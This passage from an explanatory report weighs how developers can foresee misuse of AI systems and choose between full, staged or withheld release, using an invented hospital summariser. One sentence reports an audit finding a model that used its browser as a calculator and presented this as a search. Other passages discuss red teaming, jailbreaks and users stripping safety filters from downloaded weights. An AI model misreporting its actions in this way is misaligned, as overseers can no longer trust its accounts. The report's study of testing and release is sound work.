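Outside testers also need time and access, and often get little of either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely see a model more than a few weeks before launch. Most work through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for letting them work inside the company with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. The log of what trial users typed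 is probably the most useful resource inside the company for finding unplanned uses.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions to settle before testing starts, including which version the testers will examine, which threats they will imitate and what will count as success. Afterwards the developer should write down what nobody examined, because the people deciding on release can't work that out from a list of the misuses found. For the summariser, the developer might record that all the testers worked in English, none of them uploaded a scan, and 4 of the 15 pairs of capability and actor went untried.

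### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 30 kinds of misuse and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, so the developer now knows of 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the kinds that exist, then its 24 finds are 60 per cent of the total:

total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

By this estimate, 4 kinds are still missing. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture because they estimate the number of fish by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The two doctors who checked the same summaries for errors also used this arithmetic.

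For small numbers, statisticians prefer a version called the Chapman estimate, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 = 39.8. With the usual margin of error, the total could be anywhere from the 36 already known to about 45. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the formula and notes that software engineers also use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, so far only with synthetic data.

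The estimate is too low when the two teams think alike. The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a misuse the first team missed as one the first team found. Suppose there are really 80 kinds of misuse. Anyone with a background in computer security might think of 40 of them, and the other 40 would occur only to someone who has worked in a pharmacy or a benefits office. If both teams come from computer security, the first might find 30 of the familiar 40 and the second 24, with 18 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is still 40, half the true number.

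A milder form of the problem arises when both teams have read the same article. If 10 of the 18 uses that both teams found came from it, the developer can set those 10 aside and recalculate from the rest, which gives 20 × 14 / 8 = 35. Adding the 10 back gives an estimate of 45.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on fraud and the other on privacy, they might have only 6 finds in common, and the formula would give 120. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes a similar case, in which two methods of extracting citations overlapped very little because authors cite a result either by its label or by its name. The overlap also shrinks if one team writes "sick notes", the other writes "false letters to employers", and nobody notices that they mean the same thing. With 15 matches instead of 18, the estimate rises to 48.

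A third team with a different background is the best check on the estimate. If a group of pharmacists finds 20 kinds and 10 of them are new, the developer now knows of 46, so the estimate of 40 was too low. Without such a check, it is safer to treat 40 as a minimum, since two teams hired by the same company probably have much in common. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the missing kinds are.

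### How well experts have foreseen misuse

A whole profession can share a blind spot. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, with the risks that researchers have described and with 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. They worked out what share of each list fell into each category:

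| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers hardly mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of the incidents. Some of what they wrote was too vague to help. One entry for a text-to-video model reads "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to anything from a joke to extortion.

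These shares are not forecasts, however, because a developer who lists ten technical faults and one misuse has not predicted that faults will be ten times as common. About 85 per cent of the risk sections on Hugging Face also had no real content, usually because someone had left the template blank. The comparison is good evidence that developers pay little attention to misuse, but it doesn't show that they could not have foreseen it.

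Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suggest that developers could often have foreseen harmful uses. They classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found malicious use in 198 of them. They attributed only 6 to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. Of the 41 types of harm they identified, 40 were already in the literature they reviewed. The new one was the flooding of places meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because so many people were sending in poor AI-written material.

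This record looks better than it is, partly because the types are broad. A developer could list "fraud" without foreseeing that people would use its product to forge sick notes. Li and colleagues also started from existing lists of harms, which makes it easier to fit a new incident into an old type, and they worked from public reports, which seldom include what a developer had expected.

Testers can also miss much misuse by trying only sophisticated attacks and forbidden requests. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved features that anyone could use, such as producing a realistic picture or voice of a real person. Attacks on the AI systems themselves were mostly demonstrations by researchers. Some cases, including political campaigning that blurred the line between authentic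 and deceptive messages, did not clearly break any terms of service. Covert or skilful misuse is less likely to be reported, though, so misuse overall may have been somewhat more sophisticated.

People can sometimes foresee misuse quite precisely. From 2022 onwards, people used image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and a few models that could produce realistic images drove much of this. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that video generators will follow the same pattern if developers train them without filtering out sexual material. A developer in that position needs to act on what it already knows rather than search for longer.

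### Forecasting from small tests

Once a harmful behaviour is on the list, a developer can try to forecast how likely it will be at the scale of a real deployment. Jones and colleagues, whose method extends the trend in the riskiest test questions to larger sets, convert each question's probability *p* of a harmful answer into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

because the highest scores then tend to rise in a straight line each time the number of questions grows tenfold. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

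For example, suppose that among 1,000 test questions the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the tenth worst has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the worst of 100. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore reduced the number of zeros from six to four, or by a third. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third:

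| Number of questions | Number of zeros | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But if users ask 100,000 questions, one of those questions will probably be worded in a way that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

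When Jones and colleagues forecast misuse from tests with 900 questions, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72 per cent across all the test sizes they tried, which included tests with only 100 questions. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

The method cannot discover a misuse, because somebody has to name the harmful behaviour before the test begins. The tester must write questions that aim at that behaviour and have a way to mark each answer as harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, in most of their experiments, measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword for each. The summariser's developer could not test for forgery this way, because a forged letter reads like a real one.

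Even for a named behaviour, the forecast can fail on more varied questions. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real users' messages labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when a test misses a rare kind of input. If one message in 100 million leads a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million messages will probably contain no such messages, while ten billion real messages will contain about 100. An unplanned use can easily involve such inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the forecast line. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but someone must still define the failure first.

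A developer with an earlier version in use can test a new model on real requests instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted bad replies in 20 categories and used an automated audit to look for misbehaviour that nobody had named. Applied in hindsight to GPT-5.1, the audit found the model using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. The forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real one. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they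 did better where rates had changed a lot.

This makes testing depend less on testers' imagination, but only for finding faults in what the model does. Old conversations contain only the requests people made of the old system. A trial in the hospital would log thousands of ordinary letters and probably no forgeries.

### How searches go wrong

Testers tend to look for uses like the one behind the last scandal. After a newspaper story about forged sick notes, they will try many variations on sick notes and neglect the blackmailer and the insurer. It helps if every tester writes down their own ideas before reading about past incidents. The developer can also count the attempts in each row of the table. If 70 out of 100 concern forgery, the developer has learned rather little about the other rows.

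Many searches stop because money or time runs out. The number of new kinds of misuse found each day indicates how much more the team could have found. A team that finds 9, 5, 2, 1 and 0 over five days has nearly run out of its own ideas, though other misuses may remain. A team that finds 9, 8, 8, 7 and 8 still has plenty left to find when it stops, and readers of its results need to know that.

A report that a system "passed" red teaming is misleading because there is no agreed standard to pass. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on what such tests should cover or how to judge them, and describes a concern that some are more for show than for reducing risk. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* repeats an earlier warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about possible weaknesses if others treat it as one.

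A useful report on the summariser would say that two teams of computer security specialists spent five days each looking for misuse and found 36 kinds, that there are probably at least 40, and that nobody with experience of pharmacies or benefit fraud took part. "No serious misuse found" is less useful, because a team could truthfully say it after searching for one afternoon.

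## Choosing between full release, staged deployment and withholding

After the search, the summariser's developer knows of 36 kinds of misuse and suspects that at least four more exist. It still has to decide whether to release the system to everyone, release it to a small group first, or withhold it. An invented example with round numbers helps show what the decision depends on and how much of it a rough estimate can settle.

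### Three options over two periods

Suppose people would use a system for two periods, and full release would bring a benefit of 100 in each. With probability *p*, the system has a serious unplanned use that would cost 1,000 a period under full release. The developer can't withdraw access after full release, for instance because people have downloaded the model's weights. The expected value of full release, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

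200 − 2,000*p*.

Under staged deployment, 10 per cent of users get access in the first period, and both the benefit and the harm are a tenth of their full size. If the harmful use exists, the developer's staff notice it during this stage with probability *r*, the detection probability, and stop the deployment. If they notice nothing, the developer gives everyone access in the second period. This can go three ways:

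- There is no serious use, and the two periods bring 10 + 100 = 110.
- The use exists and staff notice it. The first period brings 10 − 100 = −90, and nothing follows.
- The use exists and staff miss it. The first period again brings −90, and the second brings 100 − 1,000 = −900, for a total of −990.

Weighting these results by their probabilities gives an expected value of

110 − 200*p* − 900*p*(1 − *r*).

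Withholding brings no benefit and no harm, so its value is 0. If staff would notice the use four times in five (*r* = 0.8), the options compare as follows:

| Probability of a serious use | Full release | Staged deployment | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 102 | 0 |
| 5% | 100 | 91 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| 20% | −200 | 34 | 0 |
| 35% | −500 | −23 | 0 |

Staging is best when *p* is between about 5.6 and 29 per cent. Below that range, full release is better because staging gives up most of a period's benefit to guard against something unlikely. Above it, withholding is better because even a small first stage can cause harm, and it may miss the problem. A developer who can only narrow *p* to between 10 and 25 per cent can still choose staging. If the range is 2 to 40 per cent, any of the three options could be best.

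Releasing fully by mistake can lose a developer much more than staging by mistake. Full release loses 234 compared with staging if *p* is 20 per cent, while staging loses only 9 compared with full release if *p* is 5 per cent. A developer who is unsure whether *p* is above or below 5.6 per cent should probably stage.

### What the first stage can reveal

With *r* = 0.2, staging is best only when *p* is between about 8.3 and 12 per cent, so a rough range will seldom settle the choice:

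| Detection probability | Staging is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.2 | 8.3% and 12% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% and 17% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% and 29% |
| 1 | 5% and 55% |

If staff have no chance of noticing the use, staged deployment only delays full release. This is a real risk with forged medical letters. A developer who debates *p* but never estimates *r* has addressed only half the problem. Designing the stages well can raise *r* considerably.

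The example also assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the harm, which is false if one person with access can serve everyone else. Suppose a single website selling forged letters could do the full 1,000 of damage in the first period. With *r* = 0.8, the value of staging falls to 110 − 1,280*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 8.6 per cent, and full release is worth more when *p* is below that, so staging is never the best option. Limiting the number of users helps against harm that grows with that number, but much less against a method that spreads.

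### Choosing by the worst case

All of this needs at least a rough idea of *p*, but some decision rules do not. The best known is maximin, under which the developer chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −1,800 for full release, −990 for staging and 0 for withholding, so the developer withholds. Better detection would not change this choice, because the worst result of staging would be −90 even if staff were certain to notice the use.

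The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, for situations in which nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. A common objection is that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow the rule. Cass Sunstein thinks this objection fails when the probabilities are unknown, because it relies on examples in which the disaster has a known and tiny probability.

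His own objection is that following maximin can cost too much. Its advice is close to trivial when the gains given up matter little, as Rawls required, but in real policy disputes they usually matter a lot. In one of his examples, maximin would ban a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. In another, a society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that are up to 90 per cent likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the catastrophes, it may have no money left to deal with the hazards that will probably happen.

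The same fault appears in the two-period example if the harm shrinks from 1,000 to 101 a period. Full release could then gain 200 or lose 2, and a developer following maximin would still withhold. Sunstein would have the developer ask how much worse the worst case is and how much they give up by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. With the original figures, a developer who withholds gives up at most 200 to avoid a possible loss of 1,800, so caution is at least reasonable.

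The maximin result also depends heavily on the assumption that withholding is worth exactly 0. If overworked doctors miss an allergy because they had no summary, withholding has a bad worst case too. A developer who follows maximin but leaves out that harm will withhold almost every system.

### Choosing by the largest regret

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the gap between what an option brings and what the best option would have brought in the same circumstances. The developer works out the largest regret for each option and chooses the option where it is smallest. If the use exists, staging with *r* = 0.8 brings −270 on average, because −90 has a weight of 0.8 and −990 a weight of 0.2:

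| Option | Regret if there is no serious use | Regret if there is one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Staging, *r* = 0.8 | 90 | 270 | 270 |
| Staging, *r* = 0.9 | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Withholding | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The developer therefore withholds at *r* = 0.8 and stages at *r* = 0.9, switching at about 0.88. This seems more sensible than maximin, since better detection now affects the choice.

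Removing an option that nobody was going to choose can change the answer. Suppose *r* = 0.9 and the board rules out full release. If there is no serious use, the best remaining option is staging, at 110, so the regret of withholding falls from 200 to 110. The largest regret of staging is still 180. The developer therefore switches from staging to withholding, although neither option has changed.

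The result also depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities. The table averages over whether staff notice the use. If the developer treats "the use exists and staff miss it" as a separate case, staging has a regret of 990 in that case, and the rule favours withholding unless detection is certain. Like maximin, the rule does not use evidence about *p*. At *r* = 0.8 it favours withholding even if the chance of a serious use, estimated from good records, is one in a thousand.

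### Choosing with a range of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a rule that a developer can use with a range for *p*. The developer finds each option's lowest expected value across the range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 10 to 25 per cent and *r* = 0.8. Full release and staging have their lowest expected values at 25 per cent, −300 and 15 respectively, and withholding has an expected value of 0 throughout the range. The developer therefore chooses staging.

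Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on how people choose. Under the most distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either bet alone. For example, someone who knows nothing about the split of black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a fair coin decides which colour they bet on, their chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the split. Another condition is that mixing two options with the same fixed prize, in the same proportions, doesn't change which option a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets these and a few more routine conditions chooses as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected value across that set.

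The rule is the same as maximising expected value when the set contains a single probability, and it picks withholding here, as maximin does, when the set contains every possible probability. The developer can therefore be more cautious when the evidence is poorer. The rule's weakness is that only the top of the range affects the choice in this example. At *r* = 0.8, the developer withholds whether the range is 10 to 30 per cent or 1 to 30 per cent, although the wider range gives more reason for hope. Anyone who wants to block the release only has to persuade the developer to raise the upper limit from 25 to 30 per cent. Similarly, the lowest possible *r* can decide the choice. If *r* could be as low as 0.2, the lowest value of staging is −120 and the developer withholds.

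The economics paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a stricter test: an option passes against another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. If the developer's range for *p* is 10 to 25 per cent, staging passes against both full release and withholding, so the developer can choose it without using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the range is 2 to 40 per cent, no option passes against both of the others. The developer then has to admit that the decision depends on the choice of rule and not on the evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would lead to withholding, while a developer who used the midpoint of the range, 21 per cent, would stage the deployment.

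### Harmful uses that are not on the list

So far *p* has stood for the chance of any serious use, as though the developer could estimate it without knowing what the uses are. In practice, people usually estimate it from the uses they have thought of. When somebody thinks of another, the developer has to revise probabilities that did not allow for it.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, expansion and refinement. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the rent will go up. If she realises that the landlord might sell, she expands her list of possibilities by adding one that is incompatible with all the others. If she realises that interest rates matter too, she refines the list by splitting her old possibilities into finer ones. A developer expands a list of possible misuses by thinking of a new one, and refines it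 by dividing "forgery" into sick notes and false prescriptions.

The usual Bayesian rule for learning doesn't cover either case, because it only removes possibilities from a fixed list or changes their weights. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing lists, called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, if one event was twice as likely as another before the list grew, it should still be twice as likely afterwards, as Elmitt (2023) puts it in the review *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*.

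Suppose the developer believes there will be at most one serious misuse, and gives 80 per cent to "none", 15 per cent to forgery and 5 per cent to blackmail. A pharmacist then points out a serious misuse nobody had listed, and the staff give it 10 per cent. Keeping the old ratios means multiplying each old figure by 0.9, which gives 72 per cent for "none", 13.5 for forgery and 4.5 for blackmail. The chance of serious misuse rises from 20 to 28 per cent. With *r* = 0.8, the value of staging falls from 34 to less than 4, and another unlisted misuse given 10 per cent would make withholding the better choice. The rule does not supply the 10 per cent, which the staff had to judge.

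Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. Steele and Stefánsson discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair British coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 50 per cent each. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you now give Stonehenge 10 per cent, all of that should come from the lion, leaving heads at 50 per cent and the lion at 40. Under reverse Bayesianism, heads and the lion would have to stay equal, at 45 per cent each, and you would no longer believe that the coin was fair.

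A developer who thinks of a new possibility could easily make the mistake of lowering a measured rate to make room for it. Suppose staff have counted where sessions come from, and 90 per cent come from the hospital's network. They assume the other 10 per cent are doctors working at home, until someone suggests that a few could be forgers. If the staff estimate that forgers account for 2 per cent of sessions, they should lower the share for doctors at home to 8 per cent and keep the hospital's at 90. Scaling both shares down in proportion would reduce the hospital's to 88.2 per cent, although nobody has found a mistake in the count.

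A new possibility can also change what old evidence means. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not considered, that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary warm friendship. Similarly, staff who find a batch of letters about invented patients may be fairly sure of forgery until someone mentions that medical schools use such letters for teaching.

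Defenders of the rule could answer that in these cases the list of possibilities first grows with the ratios unchanged, and the person then learns something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, since nothing prompts the extra step of learning. They conclude that no general rule of this kind holds. The old ratio between two possibilities stays the same only under certain conditions, above all that the new possibility favours neither of them. For a developer, keeping the ratios is still a decent starting point, as long as someone then checks whether the new idea counts for or against either possibility in each pair.

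### Reserving probability for "something else"

A developer can also prepare before the new idea arrives by giving some probability to "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of an entry covering every other way the world might be, but they accept one for the possibilities a person suspects they have left out. According to Elmitt, they argue that someone who adds such an entry can, under certain basic conditions, still maximise expected value as usual. They also propose Awareness Reflection, the principle that, roughly, people's beliefs today should match the beliefs they expect to have, on average, once they are aware of more. If each week of searching has raised the developer's estimate of *p*, from 4 to 6 to 8 per cent, and the staff expect another week to raise it again, they should use a higher figure now.

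A small reserve for unlisted uses can change the decision. Suppose the listed uses add up to *p* = 4 per cent, which favours full release. The developer finds that one of its last 30 releases had a serious use that nobody had listed, so it reserves 3 per cent. The total of 7 per cent favours staging, by 83 to 60. The reserve is uncertain, because one case in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 17 per cent, but it is still a better estimate than zero, which the developer would otherwise assume without noticing.

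A reserve doesn't specify what staff should look for, so they are more likely to miss an unlisted use than a listed one. If *r* is 0.8 for the listed uses and 0.2 for the rest, the value of staging drops from 83 to 67, still just above full release.

The unknown size of the loss is a bigger problem. If an unlisted use would cost 10,000 a period instead of 1,000, full release would be worth −480 and staging −176, so the developer should withhold. The same 3 per cent can therefore support staging or withholding, depending on an estimate of the loss that rests on very little evidence. Limiting the possible damage, for example by keeping the system on the developer's own computers, may be more useful than continuing to refine the reserve.

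### The value of keeping a choice open

When *p* is 10 per cent, full release and withholding are both worth 0, yet staging with *r* = 0.8 is worth 72. All of the 72 comes from being able to stop. A developer who gave 10 per cent of users access and then went to full access regardless would have an expected value of 110 − 1,100*p*, which is also 0 at this point. The difference between this formula and the one for staging is

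900*pr*,

and economists call it option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area, which nobody can later restore. They showed that even people who care only about the average result should demand more than a small expected gain before doing something irreversible, if they will know more later.

The option to stop is worth this much only if the developer would use it. Suppose staff would notice the harmful use with probability 0.8, but managers who have promised customers a launch date would stop the deployment only half the time. Then *r* is 0.4, and staging is best only between about 7 and 15 per cent. The range also narrows if the first users can keep their access. If the developer could halt the expansion but not cut off the first 10 per cent of users, staging at *r* = 0.8 would be best between 5.8 and 24 per cent,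 instead of between 5.6 and 29 per cent.

Waiting keeps the choice open too. The developer could hold the system back for one period, test it in the laboratory, and release it fully in the next period if nothing turns up. With a probability *s* that the tests find the use, this is worth

100 − 100*p* − 900*p*(1 − *s*).

If laboratory tests are as good as a real deployment at finding the use, waiting is better than staging whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. At 15 per cent and *s* = *r* = 0.8, waiting is worth 58 and staging 53. But if laboratory tests find the use only one time in five, waiting is worth −23 and staging is still worth 53. The choice therefore depends largely on whether people can learn about the harm without letting anyone use the system. This seems doubtful for forgery, because the forgers are the people who come up with the ideas.

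### Economic models of gradual adoption

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about this kind of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

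In the model, people learn about the risk simply as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption usually speeds up as confidence grows. If economic growth is 2.6 per cent under the new technology and 2 per cent under the old one, hardly any sector should switch in the first 18 years, but about half should have switched by year 35 and all of them shortly after year 40.

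More surprisingly, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, if the new technology brings growth of 3.8 per cent. When a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The possible damage also grows with the technology's capabilities, and some sectors would be unable to escape it. This result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth should lead to faster adoption.

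These dates are illustrative and are not a timetable. The illustration assumes that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one, which explains part of the delay. The 20 per cent is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the damage of one to five times a sector's output is an assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

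In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) builds a two-period model in which people learn about harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible adoption that takes place. A 10 per cent stage would then have an *r* of only 0.1, and in the invented example staging would be best only for *p* between about 9 and 11 per cent. If the developer could also withdraw access after full release, the fastest way to learn would be to release to everyone and stop if harm appeared. That would be worth 200 − 1,100*p*, which is positive for *p* up to about 18 per cent.

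Gans compares adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm, which in the invented example means a *p* below 10 per cent:

| How people learn about the harm | Access can be withdrawn | Access cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, while pessimists may adopt more |
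| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

Pessimists may adopt more because a little use could show them that they were wrong. Gans expects laboratory tests to work for products such as drugs and building materials, but to miss much of what happens when people change their behaviour in response to a system. Misuse is clearly a behavioural response of this kind. His model assumes that any harm that comes to light does so within one period, but a patient forger could easily take longer.

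*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) has the model closest to staged deployment. A developer can give a system to a limited number of users in the first period, then release it fully or withdraw it. The chance of learning something is the number of trial users divided by the number needed for certainty, raised to a power α. Because α is below 1, this chance is higher than the fraction itself. If certainty would need the whole population, a trial on 10 per cent of it has a 32 per cent chance of teaching the developer something when α is 0.5, and a 79 per cent chance when α is 0.1. An α of 1 would give 10 per cent, the same as Gans's figure. The *r* of 0.8 in the invented example is therefore an optimistic assumption about how much a small trial can reveal, and the paper gives no measured value of α.

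Their main result is about disagreement between developers and regulators. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes works well if both sides agree on the risk. But suppose the regulator believes that *p* is 15 per cent while the developer believes it is 2 per cent. The developer expects to pay for little harm, so it values full release at 160 and staging at 102, and chooses full release. The regulator values full release at −100 and staging at 53. A tax in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator can't observe the developer's real beliefs, and developers would exaggerate their worry to get a lower tax.

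Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of the first trial when uncertainty is high, and use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. In their model, trials serve no purpose if nobody can reverse the first release, and the regulator should then allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

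The model uses the regulator's beliefs to value every outcome, so it can't show what happens when the developer is right. In the invented example, compulsory staging would be worth 153 more than full release if *p* is 15 per cent, as the regulator thinks, but 58 less if *p* is 2 per cent.

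## Designing the stages and reading what they show

In the two-period example, staged deployment was worth little unless staff were likely to notice a harmful use during the first stage. A developer has a good deal of control over how likely that is, because access can be limited in many ways. The summariser's developer could start with one hospital, with a weaker version of the system, or with all users limited to ten letters a day each. Staff would learn different things in each case, and in some cases no forger would have access to the system.

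### What a developer can stage

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places AI releases on a scale with six levels. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system. At the open end, anyone can download all of it, including the training data. In between are gradual release, access through a website, access through an interface that other people's programs can call (an API), and downloadable model weights. A developer who keeps the system on its own computers can limit several other things too:

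| What the developer limits at first | What staff can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Common faults and common new uses | Rare uses, and methods that only spread in a large crowd |
| Kind of users | How that group behaves | What everyone else would do |
| Size of the model | Uses for which a weaker model is good enough | Uses that only the full model makes worthwhile |
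| Features, such as bulk upload | Harm that people can do without the feature | Harm that depends on it |
| Volume per account | What people do by hand | Mass production |
| Access to the weights | What people do while the developer keeps logs | What they do after changing the model on their own computers |

Staging a release by model size is riskier than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four steps over nine months. If a small version of the summariser writes slightly clumsy letters, forgers will ignore it, and the developer will learn almost nothing about whether they would use the full version.

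Relaxing one limit at a time also helps. Suppose the developer opens the system to the public and lifts the daily limit in the same week, and forgeries jump from 2 to 30. Staff can't tell which change caused the jump, so they don't know which one to reverse. The drawback is that separate steps take longer.

Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, and noted that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It is probably better to measure a stage in uses than in days. If one use in a million leads to something dangerous, a stage with 20,000 uses has a 2 per cent chance of including such a use, however long it lasts, while a stage with a million uses has a 63 per cent chance. Jones and colleagues add that data from a trial with real users can partly correct for the difference between test questions and real ones, but can't correct for changes over time.

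### Taking access back

As long as the system runs on the developer's computers, staff can close an account, switch off a feature or shut down the whole system. The marketing blog SmarterX reports that Anthropic took two hosted models offline in 2026, under government pressure, after a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards).

Nobody can do this with published weights, because people keep their copies. Solaiman points out that downloadable models are also hard to monitor, and that users can more easily remove safety controls such as content filters. A developer who then finds a harmful use can only warn people and fix the next version.

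Restricting downloads to approved people gives only limited protection against leaks. Suppose each approved researcher has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of passing on the weights, carelessly or deliberately. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39 per cent with 100 researchers and over 99 per cent with 1,000. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

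For these reasons the weights usually come last. A technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, then releasing the weights. For the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes hosted interfaces or structured agreements instead of unrestricted downloads, with identity checks, usage logs and the power to revoke access. The objections to such limits are that they leave power with a few large companies and make outside research harder, and Solaiman gives both considerable weight. A developer can accept these objections and still treat publishing the weights as a separate decision that needs stronger evidence, because no later stage can correct it.

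Withdrawal has limits even for a hosted system. Forged letters already sent remain in employers' files, and a trick that worked on the summariser may work on a rival product. Honest users also come to rely on a system, and managers will hesitate to switch off summaries if a ward has no plan for working without them. The hospital should therefore rehearse a day without the summariser before the first stage begins.

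### Early users are the wrong people

Developers tend to give early access to people they trust. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government, and in September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting early access keeps harm low during the stage but excludes the people whose behaviour worries the developer.

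Suppose 10,000 people apply for early access to the summariser and 20 of them are forgers. The developer has room for 1,000 applicants, and staff would have a 30% chance of noticing each forger admitted.

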